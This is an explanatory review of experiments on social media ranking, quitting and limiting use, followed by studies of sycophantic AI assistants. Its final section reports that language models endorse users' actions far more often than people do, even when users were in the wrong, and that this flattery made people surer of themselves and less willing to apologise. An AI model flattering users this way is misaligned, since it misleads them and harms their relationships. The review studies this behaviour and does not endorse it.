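| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
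| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
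| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.038* | −0.003 | | |

Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 SD on average. This is a small effect, but hostility fell under all five rankings.

The changes in time spent were small in minutes but larger relative to participants' usual use. On average, participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, 3 on X and just under 2 on Reddit, so a change of half a minute on X is a sixth of the time spent there. Stray and colleagues report overall effects of −0.37 minutes on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. But those figures are almost identical to the ones their supplement gives for the two bridging rankings alone, and a simple average of all five rankings comes to about −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13. The direction is the same for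 each platform, but the increase on X did not hold for every ranking. Diverse Approval cut time there by as much as the ranking with the largest increase raised it.

Even so, it is surprising that outsiders could increase the time people spent on X. If the company's ranking had already been the best possible for holding attention, any change should have reduced that time. A platform whose ranking falls short of that could adopt a less hostile one without necessarily losing any of its users' time.

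The researchers measured wellbeing by asking how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and whether their days had been filled with things that interested them. The average effect was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way, so an average effect larger than that is unlikely. But the experiment changed only eight or nine minutes of browsing a day, and didn't change the feeds on people's phones. The result is strong evidence that reranking a few minutes of browsing doesn't affect wellbeing, but much weaker evidence about people who scroll for three hours a night.

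### Why people liked the new feeds slightly less

The drop in the experience index is also small, enough to move a person from the median to about the 48th or 49th percentile. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a feed built on better principles will also feel better to use.

Part of the difficulty is the index, which combines four questions about each platform: whether in the past two weeks people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or important, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. A lower score could mean more bad experiences, fewer good ones or both. The index also doesn't quite measure satisfaction. If Add News shows Ruth a report that her county is closing four schools, she might say she learned something important, was upset by it and considered it bad for the world. Two of those answers lower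 her score and one raises it, though she may be glad to have read the report.

Stray and colleagues don't know why Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the drop. They suggest that negative news upsets people, that people dislike having their beliefs contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts and left the index almost unchanged. The content of the new posts probably mattered more. The drop was concentrated among Democrats, at about 0.05 SD, with no clear effect on other participants. The study ran through an election that the Democrats lost, and that may have been a bad time to show them more political news.

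The Challenging Stereotypes ranking is the clearest case of engagement rising while users' experiences got worse. People whose feeds used it spent 12% more time on X and gave nearly 40% more likes, shares and other reactions there, but they reported worse experiences overall. Judged only by activity on X, the ranking would have looked like a success. However, the experience index covers all three platforms, and the same ranking reduced time on Facebook, so the worse experiences may not have happened on X.

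When a feed reduces users' hostility toward the other party, it mainly benefits the people in that party and society as a whole. Users might willingly accept a slightly less pleasant feed for others' sake, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they would. Add News didn't improve participants' scores on a quiz about recent headlines, so it can't be justified as a feed that they enjoyed less but learned more from.

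The results don't show that such a sacrifice is necessary. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced hostility by 0.042 SD, about as much as Add News did, with no significant drop in the experience index. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to 0.05 SD, so it may have made the experience slightly worse, but it is the best candidate among the five for a feed that is less hostile and no less pleasant.

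### Taking out hostile posts

An earlier experiment looked more closely at how people felt while scrolling. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged any post that showed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw, or about 17 a day.

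After three days of normal use, the researchers changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, they pushed flagged posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a second, with different people, they added flagged posts, which increased exposure to them by 23%. They occasionally asked people how they felt, using short questions in the feed that were designed to look like posts.

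| Change from the control group, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. At the end of the study, the researchers asked about emotions over the past week and found no significant differences, so the anger and sadness probably passed quickly. They also placed the in-feed questions to catch immediate reactions. In the experiment that removed hostile posts, people in the control group answered just after a hostile post had appeared in their feed, so the two groups' moods may have differed less over a whole session.

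These results support the earlier audits, in which readers said that highly ranked political posts made them angrier, and show that the posts themselves cause some of the anger. But Piccardi and colleagues didn't measure whether people who felt five points less angry for a few minutes were also happier with their lives. Stray and colleagues asked a similar question in the feed about anger, sadness and disgust and found no significant effect, though few people answered it and their participants spent far less time on X.

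It is uncertain whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their use of the platform. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes. In the 2024 version, this group also liked a smaller share of the posts they saw, 4.2% compared with 5.0% in the control group, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

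About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a platform could remove most of these posts without many users missing them.

### Recommending films by ratings or by clicks

Social media trials rarely ask people whether they are satisfied with what a system recommends. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have asked this of users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation website. Its users routinely rate films as well as click on them, which makes the site useful for comparing ratings with clicks.

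Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, randomly assigned 1,508 users to one of six recommenders and followed them for a month. One recommender predicted how many stars a user would give a film. Another predicted whether the user would respond positively to the recommendation, such as by clicking for details, adding the film to a wishlist or rating it highly. A third learned to combine the two predictions. Asterisks mark significant differences from the recommender trained on ratings.

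| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1* | 14.1* |
| Further pages browsed per user | 42 | 73* | 48 |
| Front page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7%* | 13.3%* |
| Front page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2%* | 4.9%* |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Training on actions roughly doubled positive reactions and more than doubled negative ones, but did not detectably increase satisfaction. Users who browsed more pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for something to watch. The blend kept most of the extra activity without significantly increasing browsing.

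Only about 60 people per recommender answered each survey question, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. The "negative" label also covers any rating of three and a half stars or less, and someone who gives three and a half stars to a film they have already seen is not necessarily dissatisfied.

A fourth recommender was designed to learn what brings people back within a week, in theory a better goal than clicks. But it didn't increase return visits, and users tended to rate its recommendations as less accurate and less attractive. Return visits may be a sound measure of success and still be hard to learn from, because whether someone returns to a film site within a week depends on much more than the last list they saw.

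### Giving users the controls

If neither clicks nor ratings capture what people want, a system could let them adjust their own recommendations. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, tested this on 1,859 active MovieLens users over six weeks. Some got a row of unusually varied films on their home page, others got the row and a slider with five levels of variety, and a control group saw no change. The researchers separated people with broad tastes from those with narrow tastes, based on the films they had rated before, and analysed each group separately.

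People with narrow tastes who had the slider logged in an average of 8.3 times, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The difference persisted for three months after the researchers removed the slider. The slider seems to have made it harder for people with broad tastes to find something to watch. They added 0.69 films to their wishlists per visit, compared with 1.03 in the control group. However, the researchers compared many outcomes across six groups, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

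People moved the slider less than once on average during the experiment. In the survey afterwards, the ready-made row was associated with higher satisfaction than the row with the slider. Sun and colleagues conclude that people would rather receive varied recommendations than adjust a control to get them.

The survey also shows that a satisfaction score can mean little. The researchers told the control group that their recommendations might change, but didn't change them. When asked how satisfied they were with the changes, people in this group with broad tastes gave an average score of 3.5 out of 5, and those with narrow tastes gave 3.2. The groups whose recommendations did change gave average scores only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher.

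Language models can give users more control by letting them describe the feed they want in ordinary words. El Malki and colleagues built a system called Bonsai that does this for the social network Bluesky. A user might ask for new research on quantum computing and European politics, but no outrage. A language model turns this into a list of sources and rules, the system collects posts, and the model scores each one against the user's description. The user can then choose how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the ranking.

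Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all academics, tried it for at least a week and built 36 feeds. Many said they discovered posts they would otherwise have missed, or got rid of topics that other controls had failed to remove. One participant liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the system would take it as a request for more. That would solve Ruth's problem on X, where answering an insult can bring her more insults.

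Having to describe a feed put some people off. They found it hard to say what they wanted, and one compared it to a judge's remark that he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Another wanted fewer posts about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people couldn't tune the war out. People using a ranked feed that learns from behaviour avoid this discomfort, because they never have to admit what they are avoiding. The feeds also weren't always accurate. When other people checked a sample of posts against the descriptions, they judged 70% relevant and said 7% should have been excluded.

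The study had no control group and few participants, so it can't show that writing one's own feed increases satisfaction, let alone wellbeing. Some participants already felt in control of their ranked feeds and thought that liking posts or pressing "not interested" worked well enough. Together with the neglected slider on MovieLens, this suggests that controls will mostly help people with a specific complaint, and that the default feed will matter more for everyone else.

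### When people like posts that mislead them

Even with better controls, users would still judge posts by how they seem, and those judgments can be wrong. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes how researchers in Copenhagen, Berlin and Dresden tested this on a small social network they had built. Nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments about political and social topics. The researchers then used these reactions to build different feeds for about 1,000 other people, whom they asked about their beliefs both before and after reading.

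People tended to find the posts with the most engagement interesting, insightful and of high quality, but these posts were also more likely to make their beliefs less accurate and more polarised. The feed that misinformed people would therefore have scored better on a satisfaction survey. By contrast, Add News showed people reliable reporting and lowered their experience scores.

The researchers also tried ranking posts by whether they appealed to different groups, or by whether they had moved earlier readers towards more accurate beliefs. Both methods helped on some topics and not on others. Participants read a few arguments on an artificial site, so the effects may differ in size on real platforms, where people know the authors and can look things up. The experiment does show that satisfaction with a post and the accuracy of what people take from it need to be measured separately.

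### What changing one person's feed can't show

Most of these experiments change only part of what a person sees. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, so many could still see their usual feed on a phone. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only in a browser, which avoids that problem but may change how they use X. Gauthier and colleagues had people change a setting in X itself. This required no extension, but the researchers could test only the two feeds X offered.

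The experiments are also limited by their length. A week is long enough to change someone's mood but not whom they follow or how often they open the app. Stray and colleagues say industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and their own participants had the new feeds for roughly that long before the final survey. None of these studies of adults can measure effects that build up over years or that begin when a thirteen-year-old opens a first account.

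The participants are also unusual. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386, and only 3,739 completed the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But people who let researchers record their feeds for months may differ from those who refuse, and those most troubled by their social media use could be either more or less likely to agree. Even this experiment could not reliably detect harm to a small minority, such as one participant in fifty losing a full standard deviation of wellbeing.

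The hardest limitation to overcome is that only the participants' feeds change. A participant with a calmer feed still reads posts by people who write for the old ranking and whose own feeds are just as full of angry posts as before. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, writers who depend on attention would adapt. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive. But it could also reduce them. Once a score for compassion or curiosity determines whose posts get seen, people will learn to write posts that sound compassionate or curious, and the score will become another proxy that no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

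Researchers can use simulations to study a feed change that reaches everyone. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) built a model of Italian political Twitter from 2018 to 2022. It first estimates which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user sees, then how likely the user is to repost them. When the researchers gave all simulated users a chronological feed, people spread their attention over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, in every month they simulated. Reposting fell only modestly. They also designed a ranking that improved all three measures, but its gains in breadth and overlap were about a tenth as large as the chronological feed's.

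An experiment like Meta's couldn't have detected such a change in the structure of a debate, because it compared individuals. But the simulation keeps the posts by politicians and news outlets fixed, so nobody in it adapts to the new ranking. It also counts only reposts, so it doesn't measure whether people enjoyed the chronological feed or felt any better for using it.

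## Experiments in which people stop or limit use

The largest trials that changed people's feeds found no effect on wellbeing, but their participants stayed on the platform. Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform or cut back, and asked how they felt. These experiments can also show whether people use a service more than they would choose to on reflection, since someone content with their habits has no reason to want help changing them.

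These experiments test the effect of using a whole service. Someone who deactivates Facebook escapes its ranking algorithm, but also loses friends' photographs, event invitations, local groups and advertisements, and spends the time on something else. If they feel better afterwards, the ranking may or may not be the reason.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

In autumn 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, until just after the midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). The 61% who would do it for less than $102 entered the trial, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate.

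Leaving the platform freed an hour a day, and people reported spending more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD. They also knew less about the news (−0.19 SD) and had less polarised political views (−0.16 SD).

About 80% of those who left Facebook agreed that it had been good for them, and several weeks later they were still using the app 22% less than the control group. Yet the median user wanted $100 to go without Facebook for four weeks, and having gone without it lowered the price of another four weeks by 14% at most. The two-selves model could explain why a month away changes mood so little, but not why people would want $100 to give up something worth nothing to them. Allcott and colleagues don't treat either measure as decisive, because people care about things that wellbeing surveys leave out and the sums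 they name are easy to influence.

A much larger study followed in 2020, with Meta's cooperation. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to stop using the platform for $25 a week. They paid 27% of participants to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

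| Effect of staying away for five more weeks | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Index of happiness, depression and anxiety | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| A person in the middle would move to the | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Time on that app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

These improvements are small, equivalent on average to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result also did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance once they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

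People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, so the trial compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps. In the 2018 trial, people said they spent less time online overall, but that finding relied on self-reports, whereas the later study tracked some participants' phones.

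The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the benefit of leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need to be replicated. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave.

These effects make the null results from altered feeds less surprising. If leaving Facebook altogether improves mood by 0.06 SD, a trial that reorders a few dozen posts could easily miss any effect on mood. But ranking could do more harm than the effect of leaving suggests, because leaving also removes friends' news and useful groups, which may make people happier. If so, a better ranking would help people more than leaving would.

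### Project Mercury and the problem of expectations

Participants who have read that social media makes people miserable may expect to feel better after deactivating their accounts and report that they do, or they may give the answer they think the researchers want. Drug trials deal with this by giving the control group a placebo, but researchers can't hide from participants whether they have quit Facebook.

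Allcott and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in the 2018 trial and found none, although the improvement was not significant when they asked about mood in daily text messages. In the 2020 study, everyone deactivated for at least a week, so the control group also saw themselves as taking part in a deactivation study. But the group that stayed away for six weeks knew it had done more, and earned $125 more. Because the effects were so small, either difference could have affected the results.

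Meta has raised a similar objection to its own research, according to court filings by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The filings describe a study code-named Project Mercury, which began in 2019 to learn how apps affect polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and social life (Morris, *Allegations against Meta*). In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

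The plaintiffs say Meta found causal evidence of harm. Their brief, which Legal Reader quotes, accuses the company of never disclosing the results and of lying to Congress about what it knew. According to Firstpost, the brief also cites an employee who insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". HackerNoon reports that Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

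The objection to Mercury's method is serious. A week is short, and people who had seen bad press about Facebook might well have expected to feel better without it. But expectations are a problem for every deactivation trial, and researchers can address it with a better comparison group. The 2020 election study, which Meta's own researchers helped run, had such a group and still found a small improvement from leaving Facebook. This makes it less likely that Mercury's result came entirely from bad press.

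The published trials don't show how large the effect in Mercury was, and the result quoted from the filings gives only its direction. If it was about as large as in the election study, Meta stopped work after finding evidence of a small average harm, which could still add up to a lot of unhappiness across billions of users.

### Separating habit from lack of self-control

Mood surveys don't show whether people use a service more than they mean to. Economists usually call a product addictive if it combines habit with a lack of self-control. Habit means that using the product now makes a person want it more later, and lack of self-control means that a person uses it more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone can be harmless, as when someone reads more Spanish every month because it keeps getting easier.

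Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, describe the two with a simple model:

next period's habit = ρ × (present habit + present use)

appeal in the moment = value as judged in advance + γ × use

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the habit that carries over, and γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is zero, people do what they planned, no matter how strong the habit is.

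To estimate both, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then offered a random subset a bonus for using these apps less, and gave a separately drawn random subset a tool for setting limits.

Participants received a bonus of about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group during that time. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that their use was partly habitual.

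The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began. Anyone who took habit into account would have started cutting back at once, to make the bonus weeks easier. Participants hardly did so, yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would lower their use even after it ended, so they seem to have understood the habit without acting on that understanding.

To test self-control, the experiment let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Once they reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. Most versions of the tool either made people wait before overriding a limit or didn't let them override it at all. Nobody was paid to use the tool, and someone with perfect self-control could cut back without it. But 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and on average they were willing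 to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

These 22 minutes understate the long-run effect of temptation, because overuse today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. For every minute people cut while the researchers were paying them the bonus, they used the apps about a third of a minute less in the next period and a fifth of a minute less in the one after. If the effect kept fading at that rate, the later reductions would add up to about 0.9 minutes for each minute cut, which would raise the 22 minutes to roughly 42. In the researchers' full model, the figure is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

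That estimate covers web browsers as well as social media, and comes from volunteers at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect. The model also assumes that people's plans reflect their interests better than their later choices do, but someone who sets a ten-minute limit on Sunday may rightly regret it on Wednesday, when a friend posts about her new baby.

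*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) also reports large differences around the average. Lack of self-control added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The bonus raised wellbeing by 0.09 SD and the limits raised it by 0.04 SD, though the effect of the limits was not significant. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

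A person can overuse a group of apps by 48 minutes a day and still value the rest of the time highly. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of lack of self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than the $100 that the median user in the 2018 trial wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

### The collective trap

People who would demand a lot of money to leave a service may not be glad it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. The students' choices involved real money because the researchers might carry them out.

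First, students said how much money they would want to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they answered the same question assuming the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to deactivate in exchange for money. Finally, they chose whether to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own, and said how much they would pay or want to be paid for this.

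| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| Leaving after others have had an offer to leave | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows are consistent because they use different points of comparison. Suppose a student values a campus without TikTok at $0. If she would pay $24 to remove it for everyone, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. If she would need to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, but she would prefer that nobody on campus had it.

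Her choice to use TikTok therefore doesn't show that it benefits her, even though she knows exactly what she wants and has perfect self-control. It shows only that she is better off on TikTok than off it while her friends are on it. Time spent, return visits and the payment someone would require to leave alone have the same weakness as measures of benefit. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, argues that a platform doesn't need to addict people if it can make leaving worse than staying.

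People who don't use a platform can also be worse off because of it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found in *Product market traps in social media* that 83% of students who weren't on TikTok would pay to have the others leave, as would 56% of those who weren't on Instagram. Among users who wished they could switch the platform off for everyone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, at 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

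To check whether some students just disliked technology companies, or the sight of other people on their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, which give people little reason to feel left out. Students put a high positive value on having these apps available to everyone.

The size of the trap is less certain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at a university joined, and participants in the Instagram survey thought this about 45% likely. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so participants' doubts may have made the trap look smaller than it is. But when asked a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a campus-wide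 break. Four weeks off with classmates may appeal to people who wouldn't want TikTok to disappear for good.

In the deactivation trials, people who left Facebook and Instagram felt slightly better, although the trap implies that someone who leaves alone should be worse off than someone who stays. They may have overestimated how much they would miss, or mood surveys may miss the effects of being left out. If the trap is real, the trials are also weak evidence of what would happen if everyone left together, which could do people much more good.

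### Daily caps that most people exceeded

Young people are usually advised to set a daily limit on social media rather than quit. Much of the support for this comes from a 2018 experiment by Melissa Hunt and colleagues, who asked students to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram. After three weeks the students were less lonely, and those who had started with many symptoms of depression had fewer.

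Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University tried to repeat this in four experiments, published in *Clinical Psychological Science*. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that more than 870 young adults took part. In the first three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people either to carry on as usual or to limit their use for three weeks, usually to 30 minutes a day across their three most-used social apps. Participants sent in weekly screenshots of their iPhone's usage records, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' own estimates.

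Asking young adults to limit social media to 30 minutes a day brought no meaningful improvement in depression, anxiety, loneliness or other measures of wellbeing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026). Variations, such as asking people to interact only with those they knew offline or to limit the apps they thought affected their mental health most, brought no meaningful improvement either. But few people kept to the limits. Of 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes. Participants had started at nearly three hours a day, and the instruction cut this by only 12 to 29 minutes.

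The experiments are therefore good evidence against telling young adults to use social media less, but weak evidence about the effects of actually using it less. The reduction was about as large as the one people achieved with self-set limits in 2020, which had no significant effect on wellbeing either. The samples were also small for detecting such effects. Even a single trial with 870 people split into two equal groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.13 SD, before adjusting for how people felt at the start, so it could easily miss a gain of 0.06 or 0.09 SD. Still, the results make large benefits from a simple limit look doubtful, especially since any hope of feeling better should have raised the scores of the people with limits.

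The Carleton participants broke their caps, but this does not prove that they were addicted. A researcher set their limit, and many may have seen no reason to follow it. Howard makes a similar point about young adults who are not especially motivated to change. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the participants who set limits chose them for themselves, and their phones enforced them. The Carleton participants also had a harder task than earlier students, who typically used social media for about an hour a day. A 30-minute cap would have halved those students' use, but it cuts the use of someone on three hours a day by five-sixths.

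Other trials of cutting back have had mixed results. Dolan cites a 2025 analysis of 32 randomised studies that found a modest average gain in wellbeing, and other reviews that put the effect near zero. One possible reason is that only some people benefit. Hunt's team found less depression only among students who had started with high scores, and the 2018 Facebook trial found larger gains among people who were unhappier to begin with. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* suggesting that young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety may gain from using social media less. But the 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, by far the largest, found no significant difference between people who started out in a better or worse mood.

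## Experiments on people who talk to agreeable assistants

The trials in which people left Facebook couldn't isolate the effect of its ranking algorithm, but assistants are easier to study. Researchers can instruct one copy of a language model to agree with users and another not to, then randomly assign people to talk to one of them.

In most of these experiments, people preferred the agreeable assistant, and a single conversation could make them more certain that they were right. Trials lasting several weeks have found small effects on people's social lives and little effect on mood or general wellbeing, except for one trial of a tool built to improve mental health.

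### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often assistants approve of what a user has done. They sent 11,587 messages to 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They then calculated

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

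| Messages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about lying, breaking the law or other potentially harmful acts | 47% | – |

The abstract says that models approved "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since no rate can be 49% higher than the zero in the second row. The 87% in the table depends on that reading.

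The rates exclude replies that didn't explicitly take a side, which were the majority. For a typical model, the first row covers 885 of 3,027 requests. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that models still approved far more often than people when the researchers counted the replies in other ways. The Reddit result is harder to interpret. In the preprint, models had to choose between two verdicts on each post, so a model that guessed at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. To show a bias towards the user, the researchers would need to compare these verdicts with verdicts on posts whose writers were in the right.

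Newer models vary a good deal in how sycophantic they are. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) gave ten of them 20 real conflicts and had the same models score all the replies for sycophancy on a seven-point scale. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Replies were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

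### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how approval affects people. In one, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the Reddit forum, such as a dispute over household chores. They read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the forum's verdict. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that either approved or disapproved.

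| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, the first two rows amount to a rise of 1.04 points and a fall of 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to make amends covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, and 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one. This may be partly because approving replies were less likely to mention the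 other person's point of view.

The live chats don't show how much of the difference came from approval, because the other assistant was just as one-sided. According to the preprint, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Suppose Ruth says that she left a colleague's retirement party early because her mother was ill. The agreeable assistant would tell her she had done nothing wrong, which is probably true, and the other would condemn her. If the second assistant left her feeling guilty and unwilling to use it again, flattery would not be the cause. The imagined conflicts are a fairer test because outside readers had agreed that the person was at fault.

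Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant, because they found people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built one for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026) by having a second model remove approving language from the replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the effect in their live chats came from the disapproving assistant.

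### Three weeks of agreeable advice

The main work by Ibrahim and colleagues is a set of five studies, with 3,075 people, on how agreeable assistants affect users' relationships with friends and family. In the first study, people said that when they needed advice, they cared much more about getting sympathy and encouragement from someone close to them than from an AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but wanted practical information equally from both.

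In the second study, people who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic assistant rated its emotional support 0.54 SD higher, and its encouragement 0.73 SD higher, than other people rated a neutral assistant's. They didn't find it significantly more informative. In the third study, people named someone they would normally have asked for advice. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

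The fourth study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal matters, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

| Outcome after talking to the sycophantic assistant | Compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller, out of 7 |
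| Satisfaction with real social contact | 5.51 against 5.70, out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Emotional wellbeing | No significant difference |

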